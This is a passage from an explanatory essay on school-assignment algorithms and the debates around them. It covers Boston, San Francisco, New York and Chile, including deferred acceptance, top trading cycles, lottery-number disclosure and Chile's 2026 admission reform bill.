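The proof does not cover Boston, where schools had priorities and families' tastes differed, and the district's records show that many families strategized poorly. Wealth also matters, because a family that can fall back on a private school risks less by ranking the best public school first. A risky list may therefore show that the parents have money, not that they care more. Che helped write this defence, but he and his colleagues conclude in their later survey that there are compelling reasons to prioritise strategy-proofness over the possible benefits of giving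 it up.

### Three properties that no rule can combine

Economists want an assignment rule to have two properties besides strategy-proofness. An assignment is stable if no child prefers to their own school one that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. It is efficient if nobody could make one child happier without making another less happy. No rule can guarantee all three properties.

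The example of Luis, Maya and Nina shows why. Deferred acceptance sends Luis to Elm, Maya to Oak and Nina to Pine, and this is the only stable assignment. But Luis prefers Oak and Maya prefers Elm, so both would gain by swapping. Nina would go to Pine either way, but the swap would violate her priority over Maya at Elm. Stability and efficiency therefore conflict even if officials know what every family wants.

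A district that chooses deferred acceptance gives up some efficiency. It treats a child's priority at a particular school as a claim that other families can't override by trading places, even when the child gains nothing from that priority.

A district that cares more about efficiency can give up stability and use top trading cycles. Each child points to her favourite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. If Luis points to Oak, Oak to Maya, Maya to Elm and Elm back to Luis, they form a loop, and Luis and Maya get the schools they pointed to. This rule is strategy-proof too, but it treats priority as something families may trade.

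Giving up strategy-proofness can reduce the waste, though it does not secure both of the other properties. If random numbers were used to break ties, officials can start from the deferred acceptance result and look for swaps that violate no real priority. Che and colleagues set out a theorem that no strategy-proof rule can make some children better off than deferred acceptance does without making others worse off. A district that makes such swaps therefore puts children's overall satisfaction ahead of protecting families who don't know how to rank schools strategically. The gains from such swaps were modest in New York's data.

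Boston considered both strategy-proof rules, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance. A community task force had first recommended top trading cycles after more than a year of meetings with families. At a public meeting in June 2005, the economists asked whether anyone would mind if two families traded priorities, and warned that a third child might then lose a place to a child with lower priority. Nobody seemed to mind at first, but opinion shifted over the following weeks. Payzant argued that a sibling priority belongs to one school and that families should not trade it away, and the committee chose deferred acceptance.

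### Which seats to fill first

The 2005 reform changed how the district used its priorities, but not what they were. People then argued about the walk zones, which gave nearby children priority for half the seats. That rule was a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and families who wanted more choice across the city.

To apply it, the district treated each school as two half-sized schools and filled the walk-zone half first. This order affects who gets a seat. Suppose a school has four seats, two of them with walk-zone priority, and eight applicants with random numbers from 1 to 8, where lower is better. The nearby children hold the odd numbers and the others hold the even numbers.

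| Method | Numbers admitted | Nearby children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Walk-zone seats first | 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Open seats first | 1 and 2, then 3 and 5 | 3 |

If the walk-zone seats go first, the priority makes no difference. The nearby children with the best lottery numbers take those seats, so the nearby children left to compete for the open seats have poor numbers.

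Two of the 2005 advisers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, studied this effect with Umut Dur and Scott Kominers in *Reserve Design* (2018). Using Boston's data, they found that changing the order of the seats could matter about as much as changing how many seats had walk-zone priority. The order in use had unintentionally undermined the compromise. Boston dropped walk-zone priority in 2013, after the problem became public.

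### The home-based plan

In the same year, the School Committee also voted to replace the three zones. Some parents wanted schools closer to home, and others were concerned about unequal access to good ones. The district also hoped to spend less on buses. From 2014, the new plan gave each family a list of schools to choose from, based on its home address. Every list was meant to include a minimum number of schools from the higher quality tiers.

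Four years later the district worked with outside researchers to evaluate the plan. O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, found that it had shortened journeys, cutting the 75th-percentile kindergarten commute by half a mile and more than two and a half minutes each way.

Access to good schools remained unequal. Neighbourhoods in the southern core of the city, where most residents are Black or disadvantaged, had few top-tier schools nearby. Under the plan, the district promised these families a number of good schools on their lists, but more children competed for each seat. The Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students* put their practical access to top-tier schools at one third of that in areas such as Charlestown and Beacon Hill. In grade 6, some families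 had fewer top-tier schools on their lists than the policy required, because the district had built the lists from schools with kindergartens and then removed those without a sixth grade.

Accounts differ on how much the plan is to blame for this. Anderson (2018) wrote in *Measuring Access to High-Quality Schools*, an article from Harvard's education school, that the plan had increased inequities in some cases. But the evaluation's summary attributes many of the inequities to patterns that existed before the plan and that the plan did nothing to remove. It also says that schools became less racially and geographically mixed, though by an amount that was "not alarming". O'Brien and colleagues concluded that no assignment system could offer everyone a good school close to home while good schools were so unevenly spread.

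Boston's more recent school disputes have also been about more than the matching procedure. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the city's selective exam schools, which admit pupils separately from the choice system. The parents who sued say the admissions policy discriminates against white and Asian students, and they promised to continue (Adame 2026, *Parents group pledges to fight on after judge dismisses lawsuit*). On December 2 the School Committee voted 6 to 1 to close three schools, including Charlestown High School, after teachers and members of the public had spent more than two hours urging it to save Charlestown (Adame 2026, *Boston School Committee votes to close Charlestown High School despite backlash*). CBS News' *Committee set to vote on plan to close 3 Boston schools* (2026) attributed the plan to falling enrolment.

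### Whose theory of justice?

*The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) uses Boston's reform as a test case to examine how mechanism design relates to theories of justice. Hitzig argues that the design brought its own theory of justice into the policy and limited how the public could criticize it.

The terms of the 2005 debate lend her some support. The economists' theory had terms for parents' complaints that the old rule rewarded gaming or let a child with lower priority take a seat. It had none for the complaint that Roxbury had too few good schools, because it takes the schools and the priorities as given. Even "equal access" meant only that families skilled at filling in the form would have no advantage, not that all children would have equal chances of a good school.

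The designers answer that these larger questions were never theirs to decide. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues wrote that a transparent rule moves some aspects of assignment out of politics and helps to "clarify which issues remain to be settled by the political process". Priorities were among those issues, and the School Committee kept control of them. But the mayor appoints the committee's members after a nominating panel makes recommendations, as Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Opportunity to Serve on the Boston School Committee* (2026) explains, so voters can influence the committee only indirectly.

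The committee rejected the trading of priorities in 2005, and in 2013 it changed which schools families could apply to. These decisions count against the strongest version of Hitzig's argument, in which the design closes off debate about values. The walk-zone episode supports a weaker version. The committee had decided that nearby children should have priority for half the seats, but the order in which the software filled those seats largely cancelled that decision, and it took specialists to notice.

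## San Francisco and New York: parents and the school lottery

San Francisco's experience suggests that Boston's reformers were too hopeful in expecting a strategy-proof rule to spare parents from strategising. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) adopted a variant of top trading cycles, the strategy-proof rule that Boston had rejected. In October 2026 the city's Board of Education voted to abandon the system for elementary schools. New York City has kept its deferred acceptance algorithm, but parents there got officials to reveal the random numbers that break ties.

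### How much of "the lottery" is chance

A San Francisco family can rank as many schools as it likes, anywhere in the city. Priorities matter only at schools with more applicants than seats. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) explains that elementary schools put siblings of current pupils first, then children from the neighbourhoods whose schools have the lowest test scores. Children who live in a school's attendance area, the streets around it, also get some priority. Random numbers are used only to break ties between children with equal priority.

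Parents nonetheless call the system "the lottery", and many believe that it is mostly or entirely random. They are mistaken, because the rules give some children priority, but chance does decide the outcome for some families. Suppose a popular school has 60 places, and children with a strong priority take 45 of them. If 150 children who share the same lower priority want the remaining 15 places, chance alone decides which of them get in.

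### What the designers assumed about families

Robertson and colleagues asked why the system had disappointed the people who set it up. They identified four values in the district's policy documents that the system was supposed to serve: transparency, equity, good schools and community. They then interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 Reddit posts by 83 people, and examined the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. The applications cover a much broader group of families than the interviews, which lean towards educated ones. All 12 parents who described their households had a graduate in the home, and none of the 12 was Black.

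For transparency to work, parents had to find an explanation of the algorithm, accept it and then rank schools honestly. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how it worked, and one said it "could be bingo in the background". Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would raise her chances. Listing only two doesn't raise a parent's chances under a strategy-proof rule, but the proof of this doesn't help parents who have never heard of it or don't believe it. Parents who got a bad result mostly wanted to change it rather than have it explained. They entered later rounds, went back to the enrolment office repeatedly, or left for private schools.

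The researchers also suspected that better-off families strategised more. Families with the priority for low-scoring areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. This difference is weak evidence of gaming, because under San Francisco's rule a long list protects families who miss their top choices. The researchers acknowledge that families with the priority may have felt less need for that protection, since 96 per cent of them got their first choice.

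School choice was equitable only if all families could use it. One parent, who had a child with special needs and no car, described being offered a school three blocks uphill. Another compared visiting schools to a full-time job.

The designers also hoped that competition for pupils would make weak schools improve. That could work only if parents judged quality accurately and unpopular schools had the money to respond. But parents relied on each other's opinions and on test scores, which are closely tied to pupils' backgrounds. Some schools ended up with about 100 pupils and others with nearly 700.

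The last assumption was that each school had room for the siblings and neighbours who wanted to attend. Some attendance areas had more children than the local school could hold, so families near popular schools could not count on a place. A guaranteed place nearby would have pleased some parents but meant little to many others, since 54 per cent of kindergarten applicants in 2013–14 did not list their attendance-area school.

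### Why choice did not integrate the schools

The district's first goal for the system was to reverse racial isolation. By 2018 the Board of Education had concluded that segregation had increased since the district adopted the algorithm, and many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. The algorithm tries to give families the schools they ask for, so it will produce segregated schools if different groups ask for different ones. According to *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), the district attributed the segregation largely to families' preferences, which differed by race and income.

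The priority for low-scoring areas was supposed to counter this. In 2017 it covered about 15 per cent of applicants, including just over half of the Black applicants. Robertson and colleagues compared schools by the share of third-grade pupils who met the state's English standard. The average share was 31.6 per cent at the schools near children with the priority, 45.0 per cent at the schools where those children enrolled, and 57.2 per cent at the schools where other children enrolled. The priority seems to have helped, but it closed only about half the gap. It also did not solve the problem of travelling across the city each morning, and a council of African American parents had warned the district that Black children faced racism in diverse classrooms too.

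The priority also gave parents a new way to game the system. According to the news site Mission Local, some gave false addresses in the low-scoring areas, and others bought property there. A strategy-proof algorithm doesn't prevent parents from lying about where they live.

Citywide choice may not have to segregate schools. Irene Lo and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019, used past applications to simulate other policies and published the results in November 2026. The economist Alvin Roth reproduces their abstract in *School choice in San Francisco* (2026). In the simulations, dividing the city into zones and reserving seats for particular groups put fewer minority children in high-poverty schools and kept journeys short, but limited choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and a priority for distance could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder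 to predict their school. No policy was best on every measure. Families might apply differently under a new rule, but the results suggest that the city could have had both choice and more mixing if it had been willing to hold back seats from some of the parents who wanted them.

### Eight years of trying to replace it

The board resolved in December 2018 to design a new system. Two years later it voted 6 to 1 for a plan under which families would choose among the schools in their zone. SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020) quotes commissioner Rachel Norton, who said that choice had increased segregation and implied that schools in some neighbourhoods were not good. The policy set goals but left out the zone boundaries, the assignment algorithm and the categories for measuring diversity, so the board had not decided which families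 would lose access to which schools.

The plan was to start in 2022–23 at the earliest. Officials later aimed for 2023–24 and then 2026–27, and by spring 2025 they had no date. The pandemic caused the first delay, and a failed attempt to close schools caused another. The Frisc reported that the district also had to cut $113 million from its budget and replace a payroll system that had paid teachers incorrectly. Stanford researchers had several zone maps ready by then. The head of a parents' organisation guessed that officials were waiting to see which schools would close.

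On October 13, 2026 the board voted 5 to 2 to replace the lottery with neighbourhood schools. It had already dropped zones, and *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the two plans that remained. Option B would have guaranteed a local place to families who applied by the deadline and let them apply to other schools across the city. Option C guarantees a local place even to families who apply late, but lets families apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes such as language immersion. The board chose Option C, although in a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 per cent said Option B would meet their needs and only 48 per cent said the same of Option C.

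The vote set a direction, and the board will take its final vote on April 13, 2027. Before then, staff have to draw the attendance boundaries, choose new tie-breaks and plan how to invest in neglected schools. The new system would start in 2028–29, a decade after the board first voted to replace the old one.

### Why record results did not save the system

Seven months before the vote, SFUSD (2026) had announced its most predictable assignments on record. Of the children assigned to kindergarten, 6th grade or 9th grade, 69 per cent got their first choice and 96 per cent got one of their choices, up from 85 per cent in 2018. Among kindergarten applicants who listed their attendance-area school, 94 per cent got that school or one they preferred. In transitional kindergarten, the year before kindergarten, only half got their first choice. The district credited its own decisions for the improvement,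 though years of falling enrolment may also have eased competition.

These figures left the main objections unanswered. They measure how well placements matched parents' lists, so they could improve every year while schools became more segregated. They are also averages, and Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rules, Choice, and Chance* that a single average can hide who gains and who loses from a rule. In one of their examples, requiring longer lists gives every child a place but cuts the share getting their first choice from 75 to 50 per cent. Even when 96 per cent of families get a school they listed, parents still have to research schools and wait months for the result.

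The most important reason is that the board's majority had stopped judging the system by how well it satisfied preferences. Supporters of the change said that choice favoured families with the time to navigate it and left schools in poorer neighbourhoods short of pupils and money. One supporter, Matt Alexander, argued that the lottery let some families escape without fixing the schools they left (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). On this view, an algorithm that gave more parents their first choice could make these problems worse.

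SFUSD (2026) gave families a simpler argument: "Where your child goes to school should not come down to luck." But the lottery had only broken ties, and under the new plan much will depend on which side of a boundary a family can afford to live. Parents from the city's south-east, where many families bypass the nearest school, objected that their children could be assigned to schools without the staff and programmes available elsewhere. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) notes that the decision went against parents' broad support for keeping citywide choice. Many seem to have disliked the lottery but valued the right to apply anywhere.

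The algorithm did not settle the dispute. Parents gamed their addresses instead of their preference lists, and the argument over whether neighbours should have a guaranteed place kept recurring. The conflict is likely to shift again, to the new boundaries. Two weeks after the vote, Boehm (2026) reported in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many parents expected to like the replacement even less.

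Under school choice, some schools had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood system could make those schools more mixed if families accept the local school, but it will not if better-off families move or pay for private school instead. About 30 per cent of San Francisco's children already attend private schools, Mission Local reports.

### How New York parents got their lottery numbers

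In New York City, more than 120,000 students a year apply to middle and high schools. Each child gets one random number, which usually breaks ties at every school on her list. The number became more important after the pandemic, when many schools stopped selecting by grades or auditions. Where schools have no other priorities, the algorithm goes through the children in order of their numbers, starting with the best, and gives each child the school she ranked highest among those that still have a seat.

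The Department of Education used to keep these numbers secret. After a parents' group called PLACE NYC and several elected parent councils demanded them, the department began in February 2022 to show each family its child's number on the admissions website (Artemov and Pan, 2026, *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*). Families see the number before applications are due. The change also brought the city into line with New York State's Freedom of Information Law.

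A lottery number means little to parents who don't know which numbers got children into which schools. The computer scientist Amélie Marian (2023) tried to fill that gap by asking families to share their numbers and results. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) draws on her study, which found that the lottery number had "an outsized impact" on where children went. It affected admission even to schools that claimed to select their students. One high school gave the maximum score to every applicant who submitted an essay, so the essay couldn't distinguish between them. Families who volunteer their results may not be typical, so the data are better for showing how the rule works than how families fared overall.

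Marian also reported that parents argued for disclosure on practical grounds, because families who know their lottery number can plan their search. One Manhattan mother learned that her daughter's number was good and had her redo the list with more desirable schools at the top.

### Who gains when families know their number

That mother would have had no reason to change the list if her daughter could have ranked every school, since under deferred acceptance students gain nothing by misstating their preferences when lists are complete. But New York capped lists at 12 programmes until recently, and even without a cap nobody can research hundreds of schools. Families have to choose which schools to list, and the number helps them choose.

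Earlier theory suggested that revealing lottery numbers was good for applicants as a group. If all students rank the schools in the same order, it raises the share who get a place, because children with poor numbers don't waste applications on schools that will be full. Naghizadeh and Wang show that the result is less simple when families differ in what they want or how much they want it.

In one of their examples, three children apply to three schools with one seat each, and each child may list only one school. All the children prefer the first school to the second and the second to the third. Each child has an 80 per cent chance of strongly preferring the first school, in which case the child values the three schools at 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Otherwise the child is more flexible and values them at 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01.

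If the children know their lottery numbers, the child with number 1 lists the first school, the child with number 2 lists the second, and the child with number 3 lists the third, so everyone gets a place. If the numbers are hidden, every child who is set on the first school takes the risk of listing it, every flexible child lists the second as the safer choice, and nobody lists the third.

| | Numbers revealed | Numbers hidden |
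|---|---|---|
| Average number of children placed | 3 | 1.48 |
| Total value to the children | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Average value to a child set on the first school | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Average value to a flexible child | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Hiding the lottery numbers leaves about half the children without a place but produces more total value. A flexible child who knows she has number 1 takes the first school, although the second would suit her fairly well, and this shuts out a child who wants only the first. When she doesn't know her number, she leaves the first school to the others. Revealing the numbers therefore helps flexible children and hurts those who want only one school. A city that must find a school for every child might still prefer to reveal them, and it can't decide this by comparing total value alone.

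When children rank the schools differently, disclosing lottery numbers can reduce how many get a place. In some of the researchers' examples, giving families a rough range instead of an exact number places fewer children than either full disclosure or secrecy.

The proofs assume that each family lists only one school and can work out what everyone ahead of it will do. Simulations with longer lists produced the same effect, but they assume only two tiers of schools. The results show that disclosure can do harm, but they do not establish that it has done so in New York.

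### How it changes the search

Artemov and Pan studied an earlier stage, when families decide whether to find out which school would suit their child. In their experiment, three students compete for School A, which has one seat and pays 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays each student either 40 or 10 dollars, with equal probability. Students can pay to learn which amount B would give them. Those who don't know try for A, because B pays 25 dollars on average.

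A student who knows she is first in line can always have A, so she gains by finding out about B. Half the time she switches and earns $40 instead of $30, which makes the information worth $5 on average. The second student can use the information only if the first leaves A free. If the first student searches, that happens half the time, so the information is worth $2.50 to the second. It is worth at most $1.25 to the third. Revealing priorities therefore encourages students at the front to search and discourages those at the back.

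Searching also helps other people, because a student who discovers that school B suits her frees a seat at school A for someone else. Students don't take this benefit into account, so they search too little. In theory, telling students only roughly where they stand is better, because more of them will then think a search is worthwhile.

In the laboratory, however, full disclosure produced the best results, partial disclosure came second and secrecy came last. Participants who knew their exact position made fewer mistakes, while those with less information struggled to work out how other people's searches affected their own chances. Some participants still made poor decisions when the experimenters told them their chances directly. Real school searches are harder than this game, and Artemov and Pan think disclosure may help more outside the laboratory. They recommend giving families the information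 early enough to guide their search.

### The case for secrecy, and whether openness restores trust

Officials who keep an algorithm secret often argue that people would game it if they knew how it worked. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) says that courts and regulators should not accept this argument without scrutiny, because secrecy can also hide officials' poor decisions. The paper defines gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve, a definition that excludes much of what applicants do with information.

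By that definition, the argument is weak for lottery numbers, because a family can't improve its number by knowing it. The argument is stronger for San Francisco's street-based priority, since parents who knew which streets qualified could falsely claim to live there. But hiding the streets would also have kept eligible families from learning that they had the priority.

Fairness between families is a better reason for caution. When New York first released the numbers, it gave families little help in understanding them, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues think probably favoured more privileged parents. Nobody could plan around the numbers while they were secret, so disclosing them without explanation may bring back the advantage for well-informed parents that Boston's reform tried to remove. But secrecy did not make families equal either, since some still had the means to visit more schools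 or consult people who knew the system. Publishing the numbers with a clear guide to what they mean would be fairer.

In 2024 New York began offering such a guide, an online tool that rates a child's chance of getting into each high-school programme as high, medium or low. Families welcomed the effort, but some worried that the categories were confusing and might undermine trust in the predictions. Artemov and Pan think these worries are justified because participants in their experiment misused the odds they saw.

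None of this work measured whether New Yorkers trusted the system more after 2022, so the claim that transparency restores trust remains untested there. The claim is most plausible where parents suspect cheating. A parent who knows her child's lottery number, the child's priority group and the last number a school admitted can check that the school followed the rule. San Francisco's parents might have worried less about "bingo" if they could have made that check. But disclosure can't satisfy a parent who understands the rule and thinks it puts the wrong children first. It also means that a family with a bad number now learns of its bad luck before applying.

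## Chile: the campaign against a national school lottery

Chile's school lottery, unlike San Francisco's, is nationwide. It covers schools that teach about 90 per cent of the country's pupils, and opponents are now trying to curb it by law. In 2025 they got the government to replace the random numbers with a fixed formula. Each child's place still depended on luck, and the opponents were no happier, which suggests that they had objected to something other than the use of random numbers.

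### What the 2015 law took from schools

Most Chilean children attend either public schools or private schools that receive a public subsidy. Until 2015 these schools ran their own admissions. *School Choice in Chile* (Correa, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes schools that interviewed parents and children, set unofficial entrance exams or looked at past marks. Others took whoever came first, so parents queued overnight. Schools did not coordinate their offers, and families often had to accept or refuse one before hearing from the others.

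The School Inclusion Law of 2015, a reform of President Michelle Bachelet's second term, forbade publicly funded schools to select pupils on social, religious, economic or academic grounds and aimed to end the fees that subsidised schools charged parents. In her message to Congress, Bachelet blamed selection and discrimination, mainly by social class, on the treatment of education as a consumer good. The law's central requirement is that schools not subject admission to "selection processes", as quoted in *Consideraciones y propuestas para mejorar el sistema de admisión escolar* (2025) by Libertad y Desarrollo, a think tank that campaigns for changes to the admission system.

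The law replaced selection with the School Admission System (SAE, its Spanish initials). Correa and colleagues designed it with the Education Ministry, which introduced it region by region from 2016. Families rank as many schools as they like on one national platform, and an algorithm called deferred acceptance assigns the places. The designers also considered another algorithm, top trading cycles, but thought the results of deferred acceptance would be easier to explain to disappointed families.

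A school with too many applicants fills its places in this order:

1. children with disabilities or special needs, up to two per class, if the school has an approved programme
2. siblings of pupils
3. disadvantaged children, until they hold 15 per cent of the places
4. children of staff
5. former pupils whom the school did not expel
6. everyone else

Random numbers determine the order of children within each group. New York gives each child one number for most schools, but Chilean law requires a separate draw at every school, so a child who gets a bad number at one school may get a better one at another. The designers gave siblings the same number at each school to help place them together.

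A few schools chosen by the ministry could still fill some places in grades 7 and 9 by academic performance. The law gave no priority to children who lived near a school, because Chile's cities are so segregated that doing so would have segregated the schools too.

### How many places depend on the draw

For the 2025 school year, 473,482 children applied. *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2025), by the think tank Libertad y Desarrollo, reports that 52.7 per cent got their first choice. Another 18.6 per cent got none of the schools they listed and kept their place at their current school, while 7.3 per cent got no place and had to apply in a second round.

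The draw can decide whether a child gets her first choice only if that school has more applicants than places and she has no priority there. Libertad y Desarrollo calculated the share for each condition by grade, and multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of applicants who meet both.

| Grade | Applicants | First choice oversubscribed | Of these, no priority | First choice depends on the draw |
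|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-kindergarten | 94,294 | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 52,659 | 47% | 85% | 40% |
| 5 | 18,523 | 76% | 83% | 63% |
| 8 | 19,580 | 79% | 84% | 66% |
| 9 (start of secondary school) | 124,647 | 54% | 90% | 49% |
| All grades | 473,482 | 55% | 85% | 47% |

The last column is probably too high because, from kindergarten on, Libertad y Desarrollo treats disadvantaged children as having no priority at any school that it estimates has already reached the 15 per cent quota. Without that adjustment, only 39 per cent of the applicants to oversubscribed schools lack a priority, and the share who depend on the draw falls from 47 to about 21 per cent. The ministry has used a higher figure. According to T13's *Fin de la "tómbola"* (2026), it wrote in one document that a draw assigns 68 per cent of pupils in grade 9. Since only 54 per cent put an oversubscribed school first, the ministry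 must have counted differently, perhaps by including draws for schools that pupils ranked lower.

By any of these measures, the draw matters least to families entering the system. In pre-kindergarten, where most places are free, 81 per cent of applicants got their first choice. Families who want to change schools partway through face the worst odds. Between grades 2 and 6, when a child can usually get in only if another leaves, the share was between 24 and 35 per cent.

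### Segregation and inclusion

Bachelet's government also wanted less segregated schools. Universidad del Desarrollo (2025), a private university, concluded that the system had made admissions easier to trace and ended arbitrary practices, but had not substantially reduced segregation. It cited Kutscher and colleagues (2023), who found that the system had increased segregation among public and subsidised schools in areas where neighbourhoods are highly segregated or private schools are common, because better-off families moved their children to private schools outside the system.

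A school lottery can mix only the children who apply. Chile provides almost no school transport, so a poor family may never list a distant school, even if its chances there are good. Wealthier families can leave the system, as they do in San Francisco.

Inclusion of children with special educational needs looks better. In *Una década del Sistema de Admisión Escolar*, Bravo (2026) reports that their number in ordinary schools rose from 69,244 in 2016 to 158,721 in 2024. He credits the admission system, though more frequent diagnosis could explain part of the rise. Nearly half of the parents he surveyed gave the system a low mark for its effect on the quality of education. The survey measured parents' opinions, so it cannot show whether children learned more or less.

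### From a budget deal to an identity number

Opponents call the draw the *tómbola*, or raffle. In November 2024, during negotiations over the next year's budget, the government agreed to suspend the random step in the 2025 round unless Congress passed a law changing the system first. In 24 Horas' *Diputada Romero celebra fin de la "tómbola"* (2024), Natalia Romero, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, welcomed the deal and asked for academic merit and closeness to home to count instead.

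The ministry and the Senate also appointed twelve specialists to review the system, including María Paz Arzola, who ran education research at Libertad y Desarrollo, and Mauricio Bravo, the author of the survey. The panel's *Informe de Recomendaciones* (Mesa Técnica Sistema de Admisión Escolar, 2025) credits the system with reducing discrimination but criticises it for not recognising good academic performance. The panel wanted to improve the system without altering its principles of inclusion, non-discrimination and transparency. *Propuestas gremialistas reforma al sistema de admisión escolar* (2025), by Fundación Jaime Guzmán, a conservative foundation with a member on the panel, proposed a bigger change, in which schools would select pupils for up to 60 per cent of their places.

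Congress had not passed a law by July 2025, so the ministry had to find another way to break ties. According to *¿Fin de la tómbola?* (Poblete, 2025), academics from two universities devised a formula that computed a fixed number for each applicant from the child's national identity number and the school's code.

In an invented example, a formula multiplies each child's number by the school's code, divides the result by 97, and ranks the children by the remainder, lowest first. Suppose Ana's number is 12, Bruno's is 31 and Carla's is 58.

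| | School with code 5 | School with code 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 84 |
| Bruno | 58 | 23 |
| Carla | 96 | 18 |
| Order | Bruno, Ana, Carla | Carla, Bruno, Ana |

The school's code changes the order of applicants from one school to another. If officials had simply put low identity numbers first, the same children would have had the advantage everywhere.

### Why the formula was still a lottery

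Alejandra Arratia, the undersecretary of education, told Poblete that the new number was not random, because it would be the same every time officials ran the system. She was right that the number would not change, and this makes results easier to check, though officials could have got the same benefit by recording the random numbers. But as long as the formula scrambles the identity numbers well, each child starts with the same prospects as any other in the same priority group, as in a draw. Parents cannot choose a child's identity number to suit a school, and the number reveals nothing about the child's needs or work.

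If the ministry had kept the formula, a child with a bad number at a particular school would have had the same number there every year, instead of another chance in a new draw.

Removing the draw did little for families as a group. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE)* (2025) reports that 52.5 per cent of applicants got their first choice in the round that used the formula, against 52.7 per cent the year before. These figures do not prove that the formula was as fair as a draw, because almost any tie-break would fill about the same number of places.

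People might dislike a draw because they can't check it, or because the result would have been different if officials had run the program a minute later. The formula addresses both complaints. Libertad y Desarrollo still called it "cosmetic", since the outcome depended on something unrelated to a child's merit and needs or to the family's affinity with the school. Its objection was therefore that some applicants had better claims than others, not that the order was random. An arbitrary but predictable order takes no more account of those claims than drawing numbered balls from a drum does.

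Supporters of the system weren't attached to the draw either. Cristóbal Villalobos, an education researcher, told Poblete that the formula kept the spirit of the law because applicants still had the same chances. Alejandro Carrasco, a member of the panel, pointed out that Congress had forced the change on the ministry, but he considered the formula technically optimal. Another member, Javier González, regretted that Congress had lost a year when it could have given more priority to pupils with special needs. Both sides agreed that the formula had preserved equal chances, though they disagreed about whether equal chances were fair.

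### The bill for mutual choice

The formula applied to a single round. In June 2026 a new president, José Antonio Kast, sent Congress a bill to change the system permanently. Arzola, by then his education minister, led the campaign for it. The bill would let popular schools choose some of their pupils again, much as France let universities select students when it ended its lottery.

La Prensa Austral's *¿Se acaba la tómbola?* (2026) sets out the details. A school that had more applicants than places in the previous round could opt for "mutual choice" after describing its procedure to the ministry. It could consider:

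- marks from grade 7 onwards
- the family's commitment to the school's educational project, meaning its stated values and aims
- attendance at information meetings
- particular aptitudes, at specialised schools
- distance from home or municipality of residence

Schools could also interview parents, and would have to reserve 20 per cent of places for disadvantaged pupils and 10 per cent for pupils with permanent special needs, if enough applied. The draw would remain for any places left over and for schools that did not opt in.

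The Chamber's education committee backed the bill in July, as Carvalho (2026) reported in *Comisión de Educación da luz verde a proyecto que modifica el Sistema*. On August 5 the full Chamber approved it by 111 votes to 28, with one abstention, according to La Prensa Austral's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026). The Senate's education committee approved it in principle in October. The bill then awaited a debate and vote in the full Senate, according to El Pingüino's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026).

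The 2015 law barred schools from subjecting admission to selection processes. CNN Chile's *Cámara aprobó reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) reports that the Chamber's text bars only "arbitrary" ones. Bachelet's government saw selection by publicly funded schools as the problem, while Kast's objects only to some kinds of selection. The 2015 law therefore postponed the dispute, and ten years later Congress is again deciding whether these schools may choose their pupils.

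### Merit, and who should judge it

The argument for counting merit is most persuasive in secondary school, because older children have an academic record. Libertad y Desarrollo found that 47 per cent of grade 9 applicants from the top fifth of their previous school got their first choice, against 56 per cent of other grade 9 applicants. Many Chileans think it unjust that, at most demanding schools, a pupil who has worked hard for years has no better claim to a place than one who has not.

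The comparison doesn't show that the system penalises good marks. High achievers apply more often to the most popular schools, as Libertad y Desarrollo acknowledges, and at any one school the draw treats them like other applicants. But this doesn't rebut the view that high achievers should have an advantage.

The second argument is that the draw ignores whether families share a school's purpose. A religious school, for instance, may work better if they do, yet a family that wants only a short journey has the same chance of a place. Arzola says the system has weakened schools' projects by denying them an admission process that suits those projects. Her undersecretary, Daniel Rodríguez, said that the government "trusts schools and protects their autonomy" (Carmona, 2026, *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso*).

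The schools' earlier conduct supports the case for equal chance. When schools could interview families and examine children, Chile's school system was extremely segregated, and Correa and colleagues consider schools' freedom to select one of the main reasons. Juan Pablo Valenzuela, who directs an education research centre at the University of Chile, warned that interviews can introduce subjective criteria and allow discrimination. He added that admission systems abroad do not usually include interviews.

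Some of the other criteria could also favour better-off families. Parents with flexible jobs can attend meetings more easily, and a preference for nearby children would bring back the residential advantage that the 2015 law kept out. Reserving 20 per cent of places for disadvantaged pupils, up from 15 per cent today, would limit this effect. But Correa and colleagues describe this group as the poorest third of households, so the quota would still be smaller than the group's share of households.

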